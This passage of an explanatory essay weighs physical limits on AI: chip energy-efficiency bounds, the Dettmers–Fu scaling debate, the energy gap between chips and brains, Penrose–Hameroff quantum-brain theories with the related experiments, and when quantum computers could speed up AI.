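Ho and colleagues, who worked at the research organisation Epoch, estimated the most operations a conventional chip could ever perform per joule. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

E = NQ + NCLV<sup>2</sup>

| Symbol | Meaning | Range they considered possible |
|---|---|---|
| N | transistors switched, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
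| Q | energy per switch | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules |
| C | electrical capacitance of a metre of wire | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> farads |
| L | average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V | voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The values for Q start from Landauer's limit and add a margin for reliability. The wires matter because a chip whose transistors use less energy still has to charge them, and their capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

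They drew values at random from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> four-bit operations per joule. Multiplication circuits grow roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could easily be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. A 207-fold improvement would take about sixteen years at the historical rate given in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

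Their estimate is generous because they based the shortest wire lengths mainly on wires inside the arithmetic unit, not the long ones to memory, and the energy figures above show how much energy memory uses. It is strict in other respects because it covers only digital chips that use electrical wires, keep memory separate from the processor and lose nearly all their switching energy as heat. Chips that use optical links or compute inside their memory could exceed the estimated limit.

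### Dettmers's case that the improvements are over

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that smaller transistors keep reducing the resources needed for arithmetic, but the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, so memory takes up more and more of each chip. For example, a large cache (a store of data beside a processor's arithmetic units) is slower than a small one made with the same technology because the data has farther to travel. He says a 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s chip would be easy to make but useless, because no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

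He combines this with a general rule that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. For years, exponential improvements in graphics processors offset AI's growing demand for resources, but he says their performance per cost peaked around 2018. In his account, all gains since then have come from features that designers could add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, a unit for moving blocks of data, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Further changes would trade speed against memory rather than improve both. He expected better ways of connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027, and concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

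Dettmers uses the same argument against an intelligence explosion. He thinks a superintelligence couldn't make graphics processors much better, because there is little left to improve, and couldn't speed up the manufacturing and testing of memory chips. He also thinks it couldn't find a much better design for AI models, because the transformer, the design behind current language models, is close to the physical optimum.

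He gives no calculation for the figure of one or two years. The rule about exponential resources implies that progress gets more expensive, but not when people will stop paying for it. His conclusion about AGI also depends on robotics, because he requires AGI to do physical work and thinks the data for training robots is too costly to collect.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who also leads work on low-level chip software at the computing company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's summary, *Research POV* (2025), reports that large training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 often achieve only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that chips answering users' requests often achieve less than 10%. Better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of the lost speed. Fu also argued that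 AI models lag behind chips, because developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older hardware and had yet to show what clusters of more than 100,000 new chips could do.

The 20% figure allows at most a fivefold gain, which would equal about four years of recent improvement in chips' performance per dollar. But a developer can make that kind of gain only once, which is also Dettmers's complaint about new chip features. The low figures for answering requests are weaker evidence for Fu than they look, because memory bandwidth limits the speed of a chip that reads a byte from memory for every step. Dettmers is worried about this limit, and better software can only partly overcome it.

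Later data give some support to Fu's case for better software. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing was therefore doing nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Some of that gain may come from the better memory and rack design that came with newer chips rather than from software. Dettmers had expected rack design to keep improving for a year or two.

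The two men debated on The MAD Podcast in January 2026 (*The End of GPU Scaling?*, 2026). One topic was state-space models, an alternative to the transformer that developers already use in some working systems. Dettmers's essay had treated such alternatives as minor variations.

### What chips cost and deliver

Epoch AI calculated that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter rose by about 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times its performance, so it delivers 37 times as much per dollar.

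Taken literally, the claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018 is false. Carlsmith priced the V100, a chip from around that time, at about $10,000 for 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. Epoch AI multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so lower-precision operations count for less. On that measure, the V100 delivers 1.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bit-operations per second per dollar, and the average chip sold at the end of 2025 delivers 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, about nine times as much.

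Dettmers could answer that one-off features produced the ninefold gain, and that multiplying by the number of bits only partly corrects for them. If the energy and circuitry for an operation grow with the square of its number of bits, then moving from 16 bits to 4 allows 16 times as many operations. Epoch's measure divides that by only four, leaving a fourfold gain. Data at a fixed precision avoid this problem. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, and Steven Ponce, who redrew the chart on his website, reads it as a rise of about 100-fold between 2008 and 2022, steepest after 2017. However, the best value in 2022 was a gaming card, and all these figures are theoretical peaks, so they don't show that memory kept up.

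Developers also pay for capability rather than FLOP/s. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of five to ten a year. Chips that improve 1.5-fold a year explain only a small part of that, so the remaining factor of more than three must come from other sources, such as better training, smaller models and lower profit margins. Even if chips had stopped improving in 2018, the cost of a given level of capability could still have fallen quickly.

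Dettmers estimated that scaling had one or two years left, and it had not stopped by late 2026. That October, Epoch AI reported that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The combined computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped through the chipmaker Broadcom doubled in the third quarter alone, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. However, Dettmers's two years have not quite run out, and chip sales don't measure how much AI gains from the added computing power.

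Higher spending accounts for much of this growth, as Dettmers predicted. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year and total computing grows 2.5-fold, spending must grow by about 1.7 times a year. Much of the growth also comes from using more electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, while the record power capacity of a single data centre doubles every ten months. Hennessy likewise estimates that demand for computing grows about twice as fast as graphics processors improve. Ten more doublings of the largest data centre, which would take a little over eight years at the current rate, would bring one site close to a terawatt, about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. The trend has to slow well before then, and progress will then depend more on efficiency and software. That would make Dettmers right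 about rising costs, but not about a wall in 2026 or 2027.

### The energy gap between chips and brains

If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 20 watts, each one takes

20 ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> joules

An H100 at peak speed takes

700 ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> = 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules

which is 35 times as much. Epoch AI listed one more efficient chip in 2024, Meta's MTIA, at 4.8 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, or 24 times the brain's figure. If an H100 drew its full 700 watts while achieving only the 20% that Fu describes, the gap would be 175-fold.

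The size of the gap depends on how many operations the brain is estimated to perform. The table applies the H100's peak efficiency to other estimates, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Operations per second | Brain's energy per operation | H100s needed | Their power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> J | a hundredth | 7 W | less than $0.001 |
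| 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> J | 1 | 700 W | $0.07 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup> J | 100 | 70 kW | $7 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−20</sup> J | 1 million | 700 MW | $70,000 |

The chip is already more efficient than the brain at the low end of Carlsmith's plausible range, but 3,500 times less efficient at the high end. If silicon reached Ho and colleagues' central estimate of its limit, a 16-bit operation would take about 3.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules, roughly a sixth of what the brain uses per operation if it performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Silicon's ultimate efficiency is therefore not obviously worse than the brain's, though today's chips are usually less efficient.

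If the chips ran at 20% of peak speed, the number of chips and the power in the table would both be five times higher. Cooling, networks and the rest of the server would add to the power. Electricity still costs less than the chips. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000.

The largest AI data centres now use as much power as a city. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, puts the largest one operating, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, enough for 47 million brains at 20 watts each. We can estimate its speed from a global average. In January 2026 the news site The Decoder reported Epoch's estimate that the world's AI chips matched more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts per H100 equivalent. At that average, 946 megawatts would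 run about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, with a combined peak near 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

That is slightly more than Dettmers's 2015 estimate for a whole brain. The data centre's figure is rough and assumes theoretical peak performance; at 20% of peak, the site would fall short of his estimate by a factor of about four. Still, this is a single data centre using conventional chips, so if human-level AI did need that many operations, silicon could supply them for one system or a few, at enormous expense.

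Poor efficiency increases the number of chips and the amount of electricity needed, but people can buy more of both. It would make a computation impossible only if the computation needed more power than anyone could provide. At the H100's efficiency, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s would take 700 gigawatts, more than the United States uses on average. At the central estimate of silicon's efficiency limit, it would take 3.4 gigawatts, less than four times the power of Colossus 2.

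Cost can still limit how much AI changes. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a forum post, considers a scenario in which AI controls large numbers of robots from a data centre, and concedes that this would not work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end graphics processors. If those were H100s, each robot would need $300 million of chips and $700 of electricity an hour. A government could afford a few such robots, but nobody could afford enough to replace a workforce.

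## Experiments on quantum effects in the brain

More chips and electricity would not help if the brain does something that no digital computer can imitate. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, believes it does. He argues on logical grounds that human understanding is not a computation, and he and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that a quantum process inside neurons might be responsible. The logical argument and the biological proposal could each be right even if the other is wrong.

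### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose consequences a computer could list one by one. The theorem applies to any such system F that includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that G is provable in F, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, and G is true.

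Penrose applied this to people, most fully in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. In outline:

1. Suppose some program F produces everything that human mathematicians can establish with certainty.
2. A mathematician who studies F can see that it is sound, and so can see that its sentence G is true.
3. F cannot prove G.
4. The mathematician has established something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

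He concluded that no program captures mathematical understanding.

The standard objection is to step 2. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be the mathematician's own reasoning, and nobody has shown that we can know our own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. A program that matched a human mathematician might also be far too long for anyone to check.

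Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that he meant only what they would accept after careful checking. Chalmers answered in 1995 that assuming we know we are sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a program. If so, Penrose's contradiction gives us no more reason to reject the idea that the mind is a program than to reject that assumption.

Even if Penrose's argument succeeded, it would not help the case for quantum computers. A conventional computer can simulate a quantum one, however slowly, so if no conventional program can reproduce human understanding, no quantum program can either. The physicist Max Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, lists Penrose among those who think that only a quantum computer could simulate a brain, but Penrose's claim is stronger and requires physics that nobody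 has yet formulated.

### The proposal about microtubules

Penrose looks for that physics in the collapse of superpositions. In standard quantum mechanics, an equation that a computer can solve describes how a superposition develops, and a measurement then gives one outcome at random. Penrose thinks that gravity causes collapse, with or without a measurement. A mass in two places at once would curve space and time in two different ways, and he argues that such a state is unstable and lasts for about

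t = ħ / E<sub>G</sub>

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E<sub>G</sub> is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. More mass means faster collapse. He suggests that the outcome is not purely random, and that this is where something non-computable enters.

Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), tubulins enter superpositions of slightly different shapes and compute together as qubits until gravity collapses the superpositions, and each collapse is a moment of conscious experience.

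The formula links the duration of a superposition to its size. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, estimate that a superposition of about 10<sup>9</sup> tubulins, spread over roughly 1,000 neurons, would collapse after 500 milliseconds. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review by Ma and Wang (2026), gives 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins for 25 milliseconds, the period of a brain rhythm often associated with consciousness. Multiplying the number of tubulins by the time gives 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> tubulin-seconds in both cases, so a superposition that lasts a tenth as long needs ten times as many tubulins. In 2014 Penrose and Hameroff started using times of around 10<sup>−7</sup> seconds, after a laboratory reported rapid electrical oscillations in microtubules. Such a brief superposition is easier to protect, but it would have to include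 about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins.

### How long a superposition could last

A quantum system stays in a superposition only while nothing in its surroundings reveals which state it is in. Once a passing molecule's path depends on the state, the system behaves for all practical purposes as if it were in one state or the other. Physicists call this decoherence, and it is why most quantum computers need extreme cold or a vacuum.

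Tegmark calculated how fast it would happen in a brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would therefore have a million ions on both sides of a membrane 8 nanometres thick. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion fixes an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres. One ion alone would keep its superposition for about 10<sup>−14</sup> seconds, and with a million ions any one collision spoils the whole state:

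10<sup>−14</sup> ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds

Firing takes at least 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds, which is 10<sup>16</sup> times longer.

For microtubules he ignored collisions and considered only the electrical force from one nearby ion. He imagined a travelling disturbance with about 1,000 elementary charges, in two places at once along the tube. His formula is

τ ≈ a<sup>3</sup>√(mkT) / (Ngq<sup>2</sup>s)

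where a is the distance to the ion, m its mass, T the temperature, N the number of charges, q the charge of an electron, s the distance between the two positions, and k and g the constants of Boltzmann and Coulomb. With s at about the width of a microtubule, the superposition lasts about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. Tegmark concluded that there is "nothing fundamentally wrong" with simulating the brain as a classical neural network. He added that even if some unknown quantum process in the brain lasted much longer, it would decohere as soon as it affected the firing of neurons.

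Hagan and colleagues accepted Tegmark's result for neurons, since Orch OR doesn't require a neuron to be both firing and not firing. They rejected his result for microtubules because the travelling disturbance isn't part of their theory. In Orch OR, each atomic nucleus in a tubulin separates from itself by about its own width, a few femtometres (a femtometre is 10<sup>−15</sup> metres). This separation is roughly ten million times smaller than Tegmark's 24 nanometres, so the superposition lasts ten million times longer, because τ is inversely proportional to s. They also replaced the 1,000 charges with tubulin's uneven distribution of charge, and accounted for water weakening electrical forces. With these changes, they calculated that the superposition would last 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds, or 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> seconds if a gel of the protein actin also isolates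 whole bundles of microtubules.

The table applies the figure of 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> tubulin-seconds to each of these times.

| Estimate | Coherence time (seconds) | Tubulins needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's calculation | 10<sup>−13</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Reply, with a few femtometres' separation | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Reply, with actin gel added | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> |

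A brain has about 10<sup>19</sup> tubulins, so Tegmark's decoherence time would rule the theory out. If superpositions last 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds, the theory remains possible, but microtubules in about five million neurons would have to stay in a single superposition.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the separation, s. A few femtometres is about a hundred-thousandth of the width of an atom, and it is hard to see how a protein could use such a small difference to store or pass on information. Hagan and colleagues also mention a shape change that moves tubulin by about 0.2 nanometres, a tenth of the radius of one of its two halves. With that separation, their formula gives only 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>−9</sup> seconds.

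They had another objection, that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions shorter-lived at lower temperatures, which is the opposite of what physicists observe. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, showed that the formula is an approximation that fails near absolute zero, so this failure doesn't count against it at body temperature. When they put distances like Tegmark's into the formula from the reply, they got about 10<sup>−10</sup> seconds, although a table in the same paper lists 10<sup>−16</sup>. They judged Orch OR incompatible with decoherence, but didn't accept that Tegmark had ruled out every quantum account of the brain. (Ma and Wang's review gives different inputs and results for this dispute, which don't match the original papers.)

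A measurement could settle the question these formulas leave open. In *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, Echternach (2026) is sympathetic to the idea of quantum effects in microtubules, but calls for direct measurement of microtubules' decoherence times as a necessary first step. His case for investigating rests partly on the finding that water in channels about 1.5 nanometres high weakened electrical forces about 13 times more than ordinary water does. Tryptophans, light-absorbing units of the protein, are about the same distance apart in microtubules. But the channels were made of boron nitride, and nobody has tested whether water beside a protein behaves the same way.

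### Light from microtubules

Tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. When many tryptophan molecules share the energy of one absorbed photon, they can emit light faster than any of them would alone, an effect called superradiance. Faster emission leaves less time for the energy to turn into heat, so the molecules re-emit a larger share of the light they absorb.

Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, measured the share of absorbed photons that were re-emitted in room-temperature solutions, using tubulin and microtubules extracted from pig brains. Free tryptophan re-emitted 12.4% of the photons it absorbed, separate tubulin molecules 6.8%, and assembled microtubules between 10.3% and 12.0%. Tryptophan accounts for only about half of the absorption in these proteins. After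 correcting for this, the team estimated that the tryptophans in tubulin re-emitted 10.6% of the photons they absorbed, and those in microtubules 15.7% to 19.5%.

The increase from tubulin to microtubules is clear with or without the correction, but microtubules exceed free tryptophan only with it. The effect is also modest. If assembly changes only the emission rate, as the team's model assumes, the corrected figures imply that tryptophans in microtubules emit light on average 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as free ones. The much stronger superradiant states, shared among more than 100,000 tryptophans, come from computer models. Echternach reports that two reviews from 2026 still describe it as an open question whether such signals need a quantum explanation.

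In an earlier experiment, Kalra and colleagues (2023) found that the energy of an excited tryptophan travels 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, less than the 8-nanometre length of a single tubulin. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that two anaesthetics, etomidate and isoflurane, shortened this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. That fits Orch OR's prediction that anaesthetics disturb quantum processes in microtubules. But Kalra and colleagues attributed the change to the drugs' effect on electrical forces between tryptophans, and a drug that binds to a protein could easily alter those forces without having anything to do with consciousness.

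Ma and Wang cite another experiment in which an excited state in microtubules persisted for 10<sup>−8</sup> seconds, and treat this as evidence about coherence. However, the time a molecule stays excited does not show how long a superposition lasts, because the molecule can remain excited well after the fixed relation between the parts of the superposition has gone. Neither the light emission nor the energy transfer involved storing a qubit or operating on one.

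### Microtubule drugs and anaesthesia

If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay their effect. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on eight male rats. The rats breathed 4% isoflurane, and the researchers timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex, the ability to turn over within 30 seconds of being laid on its back. They repeated the test over several weeks, before and after injecting epothilone B, and whoever did the timing did not know which injections contained the drug.

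After receiving the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight rats took longer.

Every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so growing tolerance to isoflurane could have produced the same result. The team estimated that tolerance might add about 40 seconds, too little to explain all 69. However, when they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, which includes the 40-second estimate. Four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days of repeated anaesthesia. A control group injected with only the inactive solution, on the same schedule, would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

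Other evidence makes it more believable that microtubule drugs have some effect. Ma and Wang report that Li and colleagues (2025) broadly replicated the finding in mice, using different drugs. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, calls the mouse result a dramatic confirmation. The evidence in people is mixed. Patients who had taken microtubule-stabilising cancer drugs needed more opioid painkillers during surgery, but not more anaesthetic.

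Even if the effect is real, it may not be quantum. Neurons also move supplies to their synapses along microtubules, so a drug that changes microtubules could alter the response to anaesthesia by ordinary means. Khan and colleagues accept that their result is potentially consistent with classical theories, but they think it favours quantum theories because those predicted it. They did not measure a quantum state. The righting reflex is also only a stand-in for consciousness, so a delay in losing it is not evidence about how a brain reasons or solves problems.

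### Gravity, nuclear spins and brain scans

Physicists can test gravity-related collapse without using a brain. In the simplest mathematical version, collapse jostles particles at random, and jostled electric charges should give off faint radiation. *Underground Test of Gravity-Related Wave Function Collapse* (Donadi and colleagues, 2021) looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain that blocks most cosmic rays, and found too little for that version to be correct. Penrose has not specified exactly how collapse unfolds, so the result does not rule out a form that produces no radiation. Even a positive result would not have shown that brains use this kind of collapse.

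The physicist Matthew Fisher proposes a different candidate, the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms. He suggests that small clusters of calcium and phosphate protect these spins for seconds or longer, and that entangled clusters could make separate neurons fire together. One way to test for such effects is to compare isotopes of the same element, which can differ in nuclear spin but are almost identical chemically. In mice, lowering calcium in the brain deepened anaesthesia, and injecting calcium reversed this equally well whether or not its nuclei had spin. But xenon isotopes with spin were weaker anaesthetics than those without. According to Ma and Wang, ordinary chemistry involving electron spins might explain the xenon result, and nobody has directly observed entangled spins in Fisher's clusters.

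Kerskens and López-Pérez (2022) reported magnetic resonance signals, timed to the heartbeat, that they interpreted as a sign of entanglement in the brains of awake people. A critic replied that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could produce similar signals. By April 2026, no independent group had published a replication.

Ma and Wang reviewed all three programmes, asking whether each is physically feasible, explains experience and makes testable predictions. They concluded that none yet meets all three requirements convincingly.

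### From a quantum effect to quantum computation

Quantum effects occur throughout biology, because every chemical bond depends on them. The question is whether the brain uses them to compute. A transistor also depends on quantum mechanics, which governs how electrons move through silicon, but a conventional chip still computes with definite 0s and 1s. Similarly, as Hagan and colleagues point out, cells in the retina can respond to single photons but pass on an ordinary electrical signal.

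To compute as a quantum computer does, microtubules would have to put many tubulins into particular states, make them interact in a controlled way before the superposition decayed, correct the errors, and pass the result to the rest of the neuron. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the actin gel could form during the computation and dissolve afterwards to let the result out, and that the spiral arrangement of tubulins might help to correct errors. No experiment has yet demonstrated any of these steps in a microtubule. The measurements so far concern light, energy transfer and the timing of anaesthesia.

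### From a quantum brain to quantum hardware for AI

If brains do compute with quantum states, whether AI would need quantum hardware depends first on what the brain uses those states for. Orch OR is mainly a theory of consciousness rather than of intelligence. If microtubules produced experience but contributed nothing to problem-solving, a machine without them might design better chips without being conscious. Penrose connects consciousness and intelligence because he thinks that real understanding requires awareness, but he bases his claim that no computer could match that understanding on the argument from Gödel's theorem.

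If quantum states did help the brain to think, the computing power needed to simulate them on a conventional computer would depend on how many qubits are entangled. Describing 20 entangled qubits takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, numbers, which a single chip can handle easily. Describing 300 takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Small, separate groups of entangled qubits inside each neuron would increase the computing power a brain simulation needs but not make it impossible. A superposition across millions of neurons, as in Orch OR, would make an exact simulation infeasible on a conventional computer.

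AI doesn't have to copy the brain's method, however, and nobody has shown that human thinking depends on solving any of the problems that quantum computers are known to solve much faster than conventional ones. AI would need a quantum computer only if human-level work included a task that the brain performs by quantum computation and that no practical conventional program can do well enough. If Penrose is right, even a quantum computer would fail at that task, and AI would need a machine that exploits the quantum collapse he proposes, which nobody knows how to design.

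## What quantum computers could add, and what has been built

A quantum computer might speed up AI even if brains do no quantum computing. Whether it would depends on which of AI's calculations it can finish in fewer steps, and on whether that saving makes up for its slower steps.

### How interference produces a speed-up

A set of n qubits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible readings, from all 0s to all 1s. Until someone measures the qubits, each reading has an amplitude, a number that can be positive or negative (or, more generally, complex). The square of its size is the probability of getting that reading. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel, because they can have opposite signs. The designer of a quantum algorithm looks for steps that make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other.

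A quantum computer can easily put all 2<sup>n</sup> readings into superposition and run a calculation on all of them together, but a measurement gives only one reading, at random. If a million candidates have equal amplitudes, the chance of reading the right one is one in a million, which is no better than guessing. The common description of a quantum computer as trying every answer at once leaves out this limit.

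Grover's algorithm, which searches a list that has no useful order, shows how interference improves on guessing. Suppose one of four boxes contains a prize.

1. Each box starts with an amplitude of 1/2, and so a probability of 1/4.
2. The computer runs a test that recognises the prize and flips the sign of that box's amplitude. The amplitudes are now 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2, and the probabilities have not changed.
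3. The computer reflects every amplitude about their average, which is 1/4. An amplitude a becomes 1/2 − a, so the three empty boxes go to 0 and the box with the prize goes to 1.

One test has found the prize with certainty. Someone opening boxes one at a time would need 2.25 tests on average.

With N boxes, the amplitude of the right box starts at 1/√N and at first grows by about 2/√N per round, so the search takes about (π/4)√N rounds. Searching a million boxes takes about 785 rounds, compared with half a million tests on average for a conventional search. This is called a quadratic speed-up, and mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better on an unstructured list.

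Quantum computers offer larger speed-ups for problems whose structure suits interference. Shor's algorithm factors a large number by finding the period of a repeating sequence. Amplitudes reinforce each other at readings that reveal the period. As the number of digits increases, the algorithm's running time grows far more slowly than that of any known conventional method.

### Speed without new computability

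Grabowska and Gunia (2024) argue in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* that quantum computers cannot bring about superintelligence by way of a singularity. Many writers have expected superintelligence to come from growing computing power, and some have looked to quantum computers once conventional chips stop improving. Grabowska and Gunia's main argument is that a conventional computer can simulate a quantum one, however slowly, so quantum computers cannot perform hypercomputation. Hypercomputation means solving problems that no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time and memory, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever stop. They also base their conclusion on the physical limits that apply to every kind of computer.

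They are right about hypercomputation. A finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, and measuring n qubits yields at most n bits, however many amplitudes the qubits had. But their conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow. Unless Penrose is right, people don't perform hypercomputation either, so a machine could surpass them without it. The physical limits are also far away. Bremermann's limit, which the paper discusses, allows about 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second per kilogram of matter, some 10<sup>29</sup> times Dettmers's figure for a whole brain.

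Speed can matter enormously even between machines that can compute exactly the same things. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, on the website gwern.net, describes an imaginary ant that might eventually understand human civilisation, given billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, though no real ant ever will. Similarly, if quantum computers could do in a day what takes conventional ones a million years, the conventional machines would be of no practical use for that task, even though they could complete it in principle.

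The part of the paper's case that concerns speed is stronger. Grabowska and Gunia accept that quantum computers may be exponentially faster at certain problems, but find too little evidence that solving those problems would lead to a singularity. They also discuss reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers have found quadratic speed-ups in how such a program chooses its next action. But its learning still depends on how many actions it can try and observe the results of, and a faster processor does not make the outside world respond sooner.

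Some people make a similar argument from problems whose answers are easy to check but apparently very hard to find, such as planning the shortest route through many cities. Most computer scientists suspect that even quantum computers can't solve the hardest of these efficiently. *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers that an intelligent machine doesn't need perfect solutions. Programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that dangerous robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours. This is a good answer to people who think complexity rules out superintelligence, but it also weakens the case for quantum hardware, because conventional chips can run those rules of thumb.

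### When a quadratic speed-up pays

Suppose a conventional machine performs r<sub>c</sub> operations a second and a quantum one r<sub>q</sub>. A problem takes N steps on the quantum machine and N<sup>k</sup> on the conventional one, where k is 2 for a quadratic speed-up, and each step costs M operations on either. The two finish together when

N<sup>k</sup>M / r<sub>c</sub> = NM / r<sub>q</sub>

which gives N<sup>k−1</sup> = r<sub>c</sub> / r<sub>q</sub>. The quantum machine therefore starts to win only on problems that take it at least

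T = (M / r<sub>q</sub>) × (r<sub>c</sub> / r<sub>q</sub>)<sup>1/(k−1)</sup>

This example assumes that the conventional machine does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly as many as one H100, and the quantum machine does 10<sup>5</sup>. With a quadratic speed-up and one operation per step, N is 10<sup>10</sup> and T is 10<sup>5</sup> seconds, or about 28 hours. The other entries use the same formula.

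| Operations per step | Quadratic speed-up | Cubic | Quartic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 hours | 1 second | 0.02 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 17 minutes | 22 seconds |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 32 million years | 320 years | 7 years |

The bottom row, 10<sup>10</sup> operations, matters most for AI because ResNet-152 needs about that many to classify one picture. A quantum computer using Grover's algorithm to search for better settings for that network, testing each candidate on just one picture, would have to run for 32 million years to match a classical computer.

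Quantum search gains less than conventional search from adding machines. A million conventional chips can divide a search between them and finish a million times sooner than one chip. A million quantum computers would finish only a thousand times sooner than one, because the time each needs shrinks only with the square root of its share of the search. Even with one operation per step, a single quantum computer would need about 3,200 years to break even with a data centre of a million H100s.

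*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) gives a more detailed version of this calculation. Hoefler and Troyer worked at Microsoft, which develops quantum computers, and Häner also worked there when he did the research. They compared a single conventional chip, similar in size and technology to Nvidia's A100 (the H100's predecessor), with a hypothetical future quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per logical operation.

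Arithmetic is slow on such a machine. Multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers takes 200 sequential operations and the space of about 474 logical qubits, most of it for preparing special quantum states that the multiplication uses up. The computer has room for 21 multipliers, so it does about 10,500 multiplications a second, compared with 5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> for the conventional chip if it is designed for the purpose.

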